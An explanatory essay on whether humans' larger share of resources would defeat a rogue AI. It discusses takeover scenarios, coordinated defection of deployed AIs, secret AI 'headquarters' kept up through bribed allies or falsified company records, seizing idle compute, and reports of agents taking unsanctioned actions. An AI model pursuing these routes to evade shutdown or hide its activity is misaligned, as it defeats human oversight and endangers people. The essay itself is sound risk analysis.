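# Would humanity's greater resources decide a conflict with a rogue superintelligence?

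## The argument that humans would win because they have more

A rogue AI is an AI system, or a group of them acting together, that pursues its own aims against the will of the people responsible for it. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, including strategy and research. No superintelligence exists yet, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about what would happen if one went rogue. A common view is that humanity would win because humans own almost everything useful in a fight, including factories, armies, money, and even the computers the AI runs on.

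Written out in steps, the argument looks like this:

1. Humans would hold far more resources than a rogue AI.
2. Humans could bring those resources to bear in time, before the outcome was beyond changing.
3. The people and institutions that hold the resources would act together.
4. The side that brings more to bear wins.

So humans would win.

"Resources" has two meanings in this argument. Premise (1) concerns aggregate resources, meaning everything a side owns or could draw on, such as people, money, computing power, energy, factories and weapons. Premise (4) concerns mobilised resources, the part being used in the conflict at a given moment. Premises (2) and (3) are meant to connect the first to the second.

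They don't have to be strong if the lead in (1) is large. Suppose humans had a thousand times the AI's resources. They could leave 99.8 per cent of them idle, through slowness or quarrelling, and still commit twice as much as the AI, even if it committed everything it had. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain how humans could do worse than that, or why committing twice as much would fail to win.

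Still, the conclusion can be false even if (1) is true. Imagine that a country with ten tanks invades a neighbour with a hundred. Ninety-five of the defender's tanks are in depots a week's drive from the capital, and the invader's tanks reach the capital in two days. They face only five tanks there, the government surrenders, and the invader takes the other ninety-five without a fight.

The tank example is a counterexample to premise (2). Premise (4) can fail separately, because effective power decides a conflict. This is the ability to get the outcome one wants despite opposition. Mobilised resources are a fair measure of effective power when both sides use similar equipment with similar skill, but a poor one when one side gets far more out of each unit or can turn the other side's equipment against its owners.

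AISafety.info's *Wouldn't humans triumph over a rogue AI*, an introductory page from about 2023, responds to the argument that humans would win because there are more of them. It says humans probably would not have the advantage in "effective numbers", for three reasons. First, an AI would think much faster, since transistors are millions of times faster than neurons. Second, it could copy itself. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a computer big enough to train a human-level system could run several million instances of it. Third, human numbers help only if humans cooperate, which is harder for people with diverse motives than for an AI that can duplicate itself and inspect its copies' thoughts.

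These reasons are not equally good. A single thought takes a great many transistor operations, so the speed ratio between transistors and neurons is a poor guide to how much faster an AI would decide, and a fast-thinking AI would still have to wait for a lorry to arrive. Copies need computers, and under premise (1) humans own nearly all of those. Copying lets an AI get more out of its hardware but doesn't give it any more. The point about cooperation seems the hardest to answer, because it directly challenges premise (3) and doesn't depend on any guess about how clever the AI is.

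In a separate article, AISafety.info argues against premise (4) using the example of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are physically stronger than people, yet humans would defeat them if they all banded together, even with equal numbers on each side. This is a good reply to the view that numbers and physical strength decide fights, but it is weaker against premise (4) as stated above, because the humans in the example presumably have rifles, vehicles and radios, and so have more resources than the chimpanzees. Human intelligence produced that equipment over thousands of years, whereas a rogue AI would start out facing opponents who already had it.

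### What it would mean to win

Most writers on the subject fear takeover, in which an AI gains lasting control over humanity's future, whether or not people die. Takeover and extinction can each happen without the other. An AI might rule over living humans, or a war might kill everyone and wreck the machines the AI needs, leaving nobody in control. Public discussion conflates takeover and extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* notes that some people who talk about AI "doom" mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, counts humanity as defeated if an AI could kill, enslave or forcibly contain all of us. The resource argument is reassuring only if "humans would win" means that humans both survive and keep control.

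Much of the debate uses the term "decisive strategic advantage", from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the book, describes it as a "level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds two qualifications. What counts as decisive depends on the circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. And dominating the world may be much harder than destroying it, since a ruler may have to be safe from every existing and future attack.

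That second qualification limits what the resource argument could establish, even if all four premises were true of a war for control. To dominate the world, an AI has to keep beating whatever humans manage to rebuild, but it can ruin the world by succeeding once. Showing that no AI could rule over eight billion hostile people therefore doesn't show that none could kill most of them.

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano did defend the argument from resources as it applies to domination. In a note for KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano argued that people who expect a small group to get a decisive strategic advantage bear the burden of proof. New technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a country or a wartime coalition. A small group with a technical lead will also do research more slowly than everyone else put together, unless its lead is big enough to outweigh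 the difference in size. Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. In the comments, Christiano added that even this would leave the team with a modest fraction of world output (a billion dollars times 10,000 is ten trillion), and that a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

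A commenter, diegocaleiro, objected that the team would not have to outproduce everyone. Controlling a well-chosen slice of the economy, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, could be enough, and so could stealing wealth faster than the world creates it. Christiano replied that a thief on that scale has to be better at theft than the rest of the world, and that governments seem likelier to confiscate a dominant firm's assets than to lose their own to it. Christiano conceded that in an all-out conflict a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against the world of 2014, because that world was completely unprepared, but would have been "quite surprised" if this were still true by the time human-level AI looked plausible. This defence of the resource argument therefore depends on a forecast about preparation, and so on premises (2) and (3), as well as on the size of the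 human lead.

### Three different opponents

People who disagree about premise (1) are often picturing different adversaries.

One possible opponent is a single escaped system running on stolen computers. Here premise (1) holds by an enormous margin. The AI has only the machines it has managed to hijack or rent. It may lose them as soon as somebody notices, and using them heavily makes that more likely. AISafety.info suggests that an AI this weak might obey humans, and that one roughly as powerful as humanity might make deals. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It was assessing the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that agents inside these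 companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. This is roughly what the resource argument predicts. The argument's weakness with this opponent is that humans can't use their resources against a system they haven't noticed.

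A second adversary is a large population of roughly human-level AIs that already work throughout the economy. Karnofsky focuses on this case in Cold Takes. The AIs are no cleverer than skilled people, but there are hundreds of millions of them or more, and companies have put them to work making decisions, operating robots and perhaps flying military drones. Karnofsky stipulates that they coordinate against humanity. He thinks the usual reply, that a balance of power would hold because many companies and governments would have AI, fails if the AIs side with one another: "What matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans." Karnofsky thus accepts something close to premise (4) and expects the AIs to win because premise (1) would be false.

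Whether premise (1) would be false depends on how many of the AIs are on one side. KatjaGrace notes that all the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still have no decisive strategic advantage, because different parties control them and they do not form one strategic unit. Grace regards this as the usual outcome when a technology develops. AIs that keep working for their owners count among humanity's resources, so premise (1) could still be true after a partial revolt, though a general one would make it false. Karnofsky's stipulation settles in advance how many AIs are on one side. That is fair in an argument about what AIs could do, but it leaves open how likely they are to act together.

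The third is a superintelligence, which is easy to confuse with the escaped system because it might begin as one. On its first day it could own nothing and run on a few stolen machines, and premise (1) would then be entirely true. The worry is what it could do next. Bostrom's list of "cognitive superpowers", as Cold Takes summarises it, includes building still better AI, breaking into software across the world, manipulating people, getting rich quickly, planning better than any human, and designing weapons that are cheap to build and able to overpower armies. AISafety.info compares the situation to a game against the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen. A spectator can't predict his moves, since anyone who could would play as well as he does, but can predict that he will win. The comparison only works if there is a large and complex space of strategies in which to find surprising ones, and the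 real world surely has one. However, chess players start with equal pieces, so the game shows that better play wins from an equal start but not how large a material deficit it can overcome.

Premise (1) might also stop being true without the AI capturing anything, if there were a sudden change in which resources matter. In the comments under KatjaGrace's guide, Christiano described how a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources could end up with 90 per cent if the capacity to do AI research went from a small part of what counts to nearly all of it. He thought this unlikely because the change would have to be both abrupt and unexpected; if people see it coming, they buy in early. An abrupt change is easiest to imagine with a superintelligence. So critics of the resource argument mostly grant that humans would start with far more than a superintelligence, but deny that the lead would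 last, that humans would use it in time, or that it would be enough.

### AI in December 2026

AI systems now exceed the best humans at some intellectual work. In October 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof, found by its models, of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) can finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress is easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and modelling an adversary, all of which a takeover would seem to require. The September instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that do well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and the November instalment describes coding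 agents that speed up AI research but perform unevenly. Agents have also exceeded their instructions outside the laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs in July, for which staff had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. The agents were trying to complete their assigned task, and the institute found no resulting harm. Security staff noticed the activity on 28 July, three days after it began, and contained it within about an hour. OpenAI did not discover or disclose two incidents that it rated critical until months later, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). No known system can take over. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) concluded in February, according to Axios,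 that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control, but in March METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to shut down within months.

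## What humans and a rogue AI would each control

On paper, humans control everything, because no AI owns property in its own name. Every factory, warship and bank account belongs to a person or to an institution that people run. World output was about $110 trillion in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put military spending that year at $2.7 trillion, about 2.5 per cent of output. The International Federation of Robotics counted 4.7 million industrial robots at work, less than one for every thousand of the roughly 5 billion people of working age. Data centres, including the many that have nothing to do with AI, used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency.

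Most of these totals grow by less than a tenth a year, but AI computing power more than doubles each year, and a rogue AI would need it first. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, measures computing power in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same number of simple operations per second. Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That puts the total at about 20 million at the end of 2025.

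Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. More than 70 per cent of the world total is in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). China has perhaps 2.7 or 2.8 million H100-equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, in which two writers reached those figures separately, one by counting chips and the other by estimating workloads. A single data centre, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI, or 3.5 per cent of the 2025 world total. This concentration makes the hardware easy to find and guard, but it also means that an AI with free access to one company's systems could reach a large part of the total.

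### Karnofsky's calculation

Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of human-level AIs come from a short calculation that he published in Cold Takes in 2022. It takes its inputs from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates what human-level AI would cost partly from the computing power of brains. It turns on the gap between the cost of training a model (developing it in the first place) and the cost of running it. The steps are:

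1. Training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ operations.
2. Running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations per second.
3. The computing that went into training would therefore pay for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running, or about 300 million years.
4. So the same computers could run about 300 million copies for a year each.

That is 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, and Karnofsky gives the range as 5 to 10 per cent. The year is only a unit of measurement, and the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it had taken four months, the same computers could run about 900 million.

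Karnofsky assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036 and that running each copy would take a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Replacing only that number with Cotra's would cut the population to 30 million. But he points out that using all of Cotra's central estimates would make the population larger, because they also imply a later date and a bigger training run.

Training runs have so far been much smaller than this. The largest known run in Epoch AI's key figures, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ operations, 2,000 times fewer than Karnofsky's 10³⁰. By his estimate of the compute each copy needs, that would be enough to run only 160,000 copies. But training runs for frontier models have grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a run of 10³⁰ operations would arrive around 2030, less than five years after Grok 4's release in mid-2025.

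A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the Cold Takes essay checked the gap between training and running another way. Developers mostly show a model each piece of training text once, so training it takes roughly as much compute as having it write that much text. On this view, the number of copies depends on the size of the training set. The commenter expected the number to jump for a few years, then level off as developers ran out of fresh text and put later spending into the quality of each copy.

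### The calculation with current figures

A more direct method is to estimate how much work existing chips could do, without starting from the training run. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* did this for OpenAI in 2025. It estimated how many tokens (chunks of text, usually a bit shorter than a word) OpenAI's models generate in a day, then divided that by the number of tokens in a person's working day.

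The second number is harder to estimate. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in eight hours. On software tasks, however, OpenAI's GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person one hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day's work. Epoch AI combined the two measures and estimated 7 million "digital workers". The table extends that estimate to every AI chip in the world.

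| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips for running models, 2025 | 480,000 H100-equivalents | Epoch AI, from press reports |
| Tokens generated per day | 19 trillion | Epoch AI, from chips and from usage |
| Tokens per worker per day | 2.7 million | implied by Epoch AI's result |
| Digital workers at OpenAI | 7 million | 19 trillion ÷ 2.7 million |
| All AI chips, end of 2025 | 20 million H100-equivalents | Epoch AI |
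| Digital workers on all of them | about 290 million | 7 million × (20 million ÷ 480,000) |

The last row assumes that every chip in the world runs nothing but copies of the AI, that other companies' chips run them as efficiently as OpenAI's, and that a human-level AI costs about as much to run as GPT-5. The result is close to Karnofsky's mostly by luck. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for OpenAI runs from 400,000 to 300 million workers, which the same scaling turns into 17 million to 12.5 billion. Karnofsky's figure of 300 million was also for a single developer. OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). If it used them for nothing else, they would support about 25 million workers, or half a per cent of the world's working-age population.

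Other methods give much lower numbers. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, as some earlier estimates did, gives only about 100,000 workers. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates 6.8 million for the whole world. It assumes nearly the same number of tokens per worker as the table does, but one of its methods starts from the roughly $90 billion a year that customers pay for AI, so its estimate is closer to the amount of work customers buy than the amount the chips could do.

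Running costs have fallen since then. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many AI agents a system can serve at once without dropping below a set speed. NVIDIA reports that its GB300 chip serves 57.5 agents at 30 tokens a second each, compared with 1.4 for the older H200. An agent writing nonstop at that speed produces 2.6 million tokens a day, almost exactly what the table allots to one worker.

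If half the power drawn by a one-gigawatt data centre reaches its chips, it could run about 30 million agents on GB300s, at the measured 61,400 agents per megawatt of chip power. On H200s, at 2,600 per megawatt, it could run 1.3 million. The difference is probably somewhat smaller in practice, because NVIDIA tuned the GB300 set-up itself, while Artificial Analysis put together the H200 one. The measured agents were copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and a human-level AI might need much more computing power.

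Capacity for this kind of work grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. The first figure is an estimate from a model of chip performance, and a check on one AI system found that a GB300 delivered only about half the predicted output, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). An error of that size is small compared with the other errors here.

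The most serious objection is that each copy might need far more computing than expected. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, an essay written after OpenAI announced its o3 model, directs this objection at Karnofsky by name. Models like o3 do better when they spend more computing on each question, and at its highest setting o3 cost about $3,000 per puzzle. If the first human-level AIs are like that, they might cost about a thousand times more to run than people had expected, which would reduce the 290 million copies in the table to 290,000. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* and GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also conclude that higher running costs would mean fewer copies of each new model.

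Gwern, commenting on the essay, replied that the expense is temporary. A developer can use the costly version to produce worked solutions, then train the next model on them so that it can find the answer without the long search. Go programs developed this way, and the final versions were superhuman and cheap to run. Price data from Epoch AI support this reply. The cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, so a thousandfold premium would disappear in one to three years. The first human-level AIs might therefore be scarce, and the large population would come somewhat later.

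### Why a copy is not a worker

A digital worker is a unit of output on tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI itself says that seven million of them could not take over seven million jobs, because most jobs include tasks that AI does badly or not at all.

An AI can use the same computing power to run fewer copies of itself at a higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expects a leading company to be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027, using 6 per cent of its computing power. In an hour, they would do as much thinking as 50 million copies at human speed. The faster copies would be better at long chains of reasoning, in which each step depends on the one before, but there would be fewer of them to watch many things at once. The table already includes the threefold gain from working around the clock, because it compares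 a chip's output over a full day with one person's shift.

Copies of an AI can share what each one learns. Epoch AI expects that millions of AIs pooling their experience would pick up missing skills much faster than people do. The copies would also share blind spots, so a trick that fools one would probably fool the others. Millions of people would be less likely to all fall for the same trick.

Copies of the AI also have no bodies. A commenter under the Cold Takes essay argued that an AI that got rid of humans would need robots to run power stations, drive lorries and build more robots, and guessed that a million humanoid ones would be enough. Another replied that the AI could keep running for decades on existing chips and scrap. Either way, it would depend on human labour until it had its own robot industry, and people disagree about how quickly it could build one.

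Finally, a rogue AI would need chips that are already in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Google and Meta use theirs partly to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and that cloud companies rent theirs to customers. A secret copy therefore takes computing time from someone who is paying for it. The AIs that humans would use to defend themselves run on the same chips, so any of the 290 million that the rogue AI gained would be lost to humans.

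A rogue AI could have far less labour than humanity overall but far more in AI research, the one field where labour improves the AI itself. Seven million digital workers are few compared with a global workforce of billions, but Epoch AI estimates that the frontier AI companies employ only about 10,000 people in total. If all the digital workers did AI research, they would outnumber the human staff 700 to one.

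### Whose instructions the machines follow

Nominal control is legal ownership or formal command, while effective control belongs to whoever's instructions a thing actually follows. The same party usually has both, but in AI computing they are already split between different companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, yet together they were using about 2.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The cloud companies that own the chips can lock a tenant out, but they don't decide day to day what the tenant's programs do.

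An AI that gained control of the systems of a company that rents chips could run its programs on those chips without owning them or having a contract to use them. A count of who owns what would stay the same.

Suppose an army has 1,000 drones, of which people fly 100 and AI systems fly 900 on human orders. On paper, humans have all 1,000. If the AI systems all stop obeying at the same moment, humans control 100 and the AIs control 900, even though nobody has built, bought or captured any drones. An inspection the day before would have found every drone in its place.

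Humans might still be able to ground some of the 900, by withholding fuel or using a cut-off that the AI doesn't run. Let *d* be the share of a resource that defects, and *r* the share of the defecting part that people manage to disable quickly. Humans keep 1 − *d* and the AIs get *d*(1 − *r*), so the AIs come out ahead when

*d* > 1 ÷ (2 − *r*).

With no cut-off, the AIs need just over half of the total to outmatch the humans. If people can disable 90 per cent of whatever defects, the AIs need 91 per cent. In the example, 900 of the army's 1,000 drones defect, so the AIs end up slightly behind, with 90 working drones to the army's 100. A good cut-off therefore helps the humans a great deal, but it does not give them back the drones they have disabled, and an army reduced to 100 drones would be in a weak position if somebody else were also about to invade.

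The formula treats each unit as independent of the others, which is roughly right for drones but wrong for logistics. If a port's scheduling system has defected, the port still has its cranes and dockers, but hardly anything moves, so people lose more than the share that defected. The AI gains less than that share, because a human lorry driver can refuse to drive the route it plans. Control is often partial in this way, and most physical machines today need people to fuel and repair them.

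The answer also depends on *d*, and so on whether AIs with different makers and owners would act together. If one company's systems defect and the rest keep working for their owners, *d* may be a few per cent. Karnofsky instead assumes that the AIs behave well while their role in the economy grows, then act together once they can win. In that scenario, people would keep handing over more of the economy as long as nothing seemed wrong.

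### Cutting the power

People can cut off a rogue AI's electricity, which is a stronger advantage than writers on AI risk sometimes allow. Chips don't run without power, and AI computing draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Nobody can hide a load that large. Police can also occupy a building, a cloud company can close an account, and a bank can refuse a payment. Consistent with this, METR found that AI agents in early 2026 could not have kept a large rogue deployment going against a determined effort to shut it down. A commenter on the Cold Takes essay added that a rogue AI would urgently need to seize other powerful computers before somebody built a rival to it, and that people would notice the seizures.

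Karnofsky agrees that shutdown would be a real problem for the AIs, but he thinks they would look for a "headquarters", property where their servers are safe. Human allies who had been bribed, threatened or deceived could rent it in their own names. Or AIs inside a company could falsify its records to show ordinary work while using its servers for something else. Once a headquarters had enough weapons or friends, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack some small countries. He thinks a fairly modest site could house a huge population of AIs.

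Current figures support him about the size. On the benchmark above, a building that draws 10 megawatts, about what a large factory uses, could run about 300,000 agents if half of the power reached the chips. The hardware would be difficult to get, because the building would need more than 5,000 of the newest chips. Smugglers have shown that people can do this, but not yet that an AI can. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. The example also supports the other side, since an outside group found the gap using public trade statistics, though only after the trade had taken place.

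An AI might not need to move any chips. Karnofsky also considers a world in which people are cautious and run few human-level AIs. He thinks it would in many ways be even more dangerous, because idle computing power would be available to the first AI that escaped. Carl Shulman describes this as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Much computing power may already be idle. ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads assumes that only about 20 per cent of China's AI chips are working at any time. This is a guess based on conversations, but even if the true share is twice as high, most of the chips are idle.

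Switching off AI would also stop whatever depends on it. A company that runs its payroll, warehouses and security on AI would lose all three. Karnofsky expects that people who switched AI off everywhere would get little value from their own servers and robots, while the headquarters kept making full use of its own. In the formula, both *r* and *d* would be high.

Unplugging looks like a strong answer to a rogue AI that is small, identified and not yet useful to anyone. It gets weaker as AIs do more of society's work, and people can't use it until they know the rogue AI exists.

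### The count for each kind of opponent

The table below gives the three tallies. The first row assumes, fairly generously, that an escaped system has got hold of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

| Opponent | What the AI side controls | What humans control |
|---|---|---|
| One escaped system | 0.05% of AI computing power; about 150,000 digital workers; whatever money it can earn or steal | 99.95% of AI computing power; practically all of everything else |
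| All working AIs, defecting together | Up to 20 million H100-equivalents until people cut the power; about 290 million digital workers; the machines they operate | 5 billion people of working age; every machine and weapon that does not take orders from an AI |
| A superintelligence | On the first day, the same as the escaped system; later, whatever it can make follow its instructions | On the first day, nearly everything; later, the rest |

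Humans have about 2,000 times as much AI computing power as the escaped system, and a much larger advantage in weapons, energy and people. Premise (1) holds in this case even if several of the estimates above are badly wrong.

In the second case, humanity's lead depends on when the conflict happens. On the 2025 figures, the AIs would have one digital worker for every 17 people of working age. They would have little capacity for manual work, because most of the world's industrial robots stand in one place and do one job. But the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If the total stock grew at that pace, there would be as many digital workers as people of working age by about the end of 2028, even if each copy ran no more efficiently. Satariano, Mozur and colleagues report a similar forecast in *The impending, inescapable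 deluge of artificial intelligence*, of ten times as many AI chips by the end of 2028 as in August 2026. Humans would still have nearly all the capacity for manual work. Whether they would still have most of the weapons depends on how many they had put under AI control by then.

Counting digital workers stops being a useful measure for a superintelligence, because it treats a thousand ordinary engineers as equal to one system that can design something none of them would ever have thought of. Comparing material resources still gives a starting position, with humanity ahead 2,000 to one in computing power on the assumption above. That lead would then shrink at a rate that depends on how many of other people's machines the AI could take over before anyone stopped it.

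## Whether a larger share of resources secures a larger share of the future

Premise (4), that the side that brings more to bear wins, has a better defence than a comparison of military hardware. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which humans control 99 per cent of all resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those of the people it works for, controls 1 per cent. Christiano suggests that humans might then hope for at least 99 per cent of the universe's resources, in expectation, to go to things humans like.

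Keeping 99 per cent "in expectation" could mean that humans are sure to keep 99 per cent of everything, or that they have a 99 per cent chance of keeping it all and a 1 per cent chance of losing it all. Economic competition would probably end in a split, while a war would probably end with a single winner, and the argument is supposed to cover both. Humans' own AI systems count towards the 99 per cent.

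### Taylor's theorem

Christiano bases the figure on Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which contains a theorem about players dividing a fixed prize. Each of *n* players submits an action, and the rules split the prize among them. No share is negative, and the shares add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The split may depend on some fact about the world that no player knows. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swapped actions, they would also swap shares, and nobody else's share would change. Players can form coalitions, and a coalition's policy assigns an action to each member, possibly at random. In Christiano's case, each player represents an equal slice of the world's resources.

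Small coalitions can't count on getting anything. Suppose each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and everyone who named the most popular number shares the prize equally. A coalition with 51 per cent of the players can pick a number at random and have all its members name it. Each outsider has one chance in 1,000 of guessing that number, so the outsiders together expect at most 0.1 per cent of the prize.

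Large coalitions do have a guarantee. Let *k* be a whole number greater than 1. If a coalition has at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the players, and knows the other coalitions' policies, then it has a policy that wins at least (*k* − 1)/*k* of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be. In Christiano's case *k* is 100, and the proof goes like this:

1. The AI has one player in every hundred.
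2. The humans divide into 99 groups, each the same size as the AI's coalition.
3. Each group chooses its actions by the AI's policy, independently of the other groups.
4. The game is symmetric and all 100 groups follow the same policy, so they all expect the same share.
5. The shares add up to 1, so each group expects 1/100, and the humans together expect 99/100.

The theorem's assumptions are surprisingly weak in some ways. Humans don't need to understand the world better than the AI does, since they copy whatever use it makes of its understanding. They also don't need to act as one, because the proof only has people coordinate within groups of the AI's size. This matters because, as Taylor points out, a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so humans could hardly keep a plan secret across 99 per cent of the world. Premise (3) of the resource argument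 was a much stronger assumption.

A smaller majority can end up with less than its initial share. In a five-player game from the discussion of Taylor's theorem, each player picks red or blue, everyone who picked the more popular colour pays a dollar, and the players who picked the other colour share the money. Two allies pick different colours. The other three do best by splitting two and one, but they still lose 50 cents in total to the allies. If every player starts with a dollar, the three start with 60 per cent of the money and end with 50 per cent. They lose because three players can't divide evenly into groups of two, the size of the alliance. At 99 to 1, the majority can divide evenly into groups of one, so this problem doesn't affect Christiano's case.

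Knowing the AI's policy is the hard part, partly because the AI might hide it. The best way to gain resources also depends on one's circumstances; a bank, for example, can't do what a mining company does. So humans would have to copy how the AI turns its circumstances into a plan, and Taylor doesn't see an obvious way to work that out from another agent's policy.

### The proof about Hex

The name "strategy-stealing" comes from an older proof by the mathematician John Nash about the board game Hex, which Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, retell. Two players take turns colouring hexagons. Red tries to connect the top of the board to the bottom, and Blue tries to connect the left side to the right. Once the board is full, exactly one of them has succeeded, so there are no draws. Nash showed that the player who moves first can always win:

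1. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always wins.
2. The first player could colour any hexagon, then pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy.
3. The extra hexagon does no harm, because having more of one's own colour never breaks a path.
4. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible. So the second player has no such strategy, and the first player must have one.

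A similar proof works for Chomp, in which players take turns eating squares from a chocolate bar with one poisoned corner. Whoever chooses a square also eats everything below it and to its left, and whoever eats the poison loses. The first player could begin by eating only the corner opposite the poison. If the second player has a winning reply, the first player could have opened with that move instead.

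These proofs show that a winning strategy exists without showing what it is, and no player in them watches an opponent or copies a move. Bodwin and Grossman prove that, for the general classes of games to which Hex and Chomp belong, finding the winning first move is "PSPACE-hard", meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Computer scientists think such problems have no fast solution in general, although Hex itself may be easier than its class.

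Humans with 99 per cent of the world's resources could be in the same position as the first player in Hex. They might have a strategy that keeps their share safe, know that one exists, and still lose because they can't find it. A superintelligence is better at finding strategies than they are, so they would need an AI of their own to find it.

### Christiano's assumption

Hex and Taylor's game are symmetric by definition, but the real world isn't. Christiano therefore assumes that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would win them a similar amount of flexible influence. He calls influence flexible if people can decide later how to use it, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. Money and computing power are both flexible in this sense.

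The assumption is much more plausible if it is restricted to flexible influence. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* considers an AI that gets hold of 10 per cent of humanity's power and uses all of it to make paperclips. Humans don't need to copy this, because paperclips don't help the AI gain further power, so humans lose no more than the original 10 per cent. They only need to match the strategies that make the AI more powerful, and many of these are useful for almost any purpose. Christiano notes that if an AI makes money by trading shares, an AI that works for people can make the same trades and put the proceeds in their account.

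The essay compares humanity to a hedge fund with a million dollars that hands $100,000 to a rival by mistake. The fund can divide its remaining $900,000 into nine funds and have each one invest as the rival does. But it can't copy the rival if the rival keeps its methods secret, or if those methods depend on machine-learning engineers that the fund doesn't have. A detailed enough description can make up for a lack of skill, since a fund with the rival's source code and data could run the program itself. But a person who knew exactly how a Go program searches through possible moves still couldn't do the search.

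Christiano admits that there is no clean argument for the assumption and offers it as a plausible default. Readers of the forum where he posted it were more doubtful. Twenty-three of them later estimated the probability that the assumption is close enough to true to act on. Their answers ranged from 5 to 75 per cent, with a median of 28.

### How the assumption fails in a conflict

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and considers the failure of alignment the most important. If people can build very capable AIs but can't make them share human aims, then building one is a good plan only for somebody who wants whatever such AIs happen to want. Humans would still own 99 per cent of the computers but have no trustworthy AI to run on them.

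In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai argued that even a loyal AI might not be enough. Someone playing chess against a superhuman program can see that it is getting the better position, but can only do the same by letting another program choose every move. Similarly, an AI that gathers only the resources its user recognises as valuable would lose to one that plans for itself. Christiano replied that the user's AI would know what rival AIs were gathering. If the user expected those things to be more useful, the AI would serve the user best by gathering them too. This seems right, but it requires people to trust their AI with plans they couldn't have made or fully checked, which makes alignment even more important.

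In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah accepted most of the argument. If humans had solved alignment, held 99 per cent of resources and weren't fighting one another, Shah expected them to keep at least 99 per cent, but was less sure how the world would reach that position. In the scenarios Shah usually worries about, people deploy unaligned AIs anyway, and those AIs end up with most of the resources. That would make premise (1) false, as in Karnofsky's scenario.

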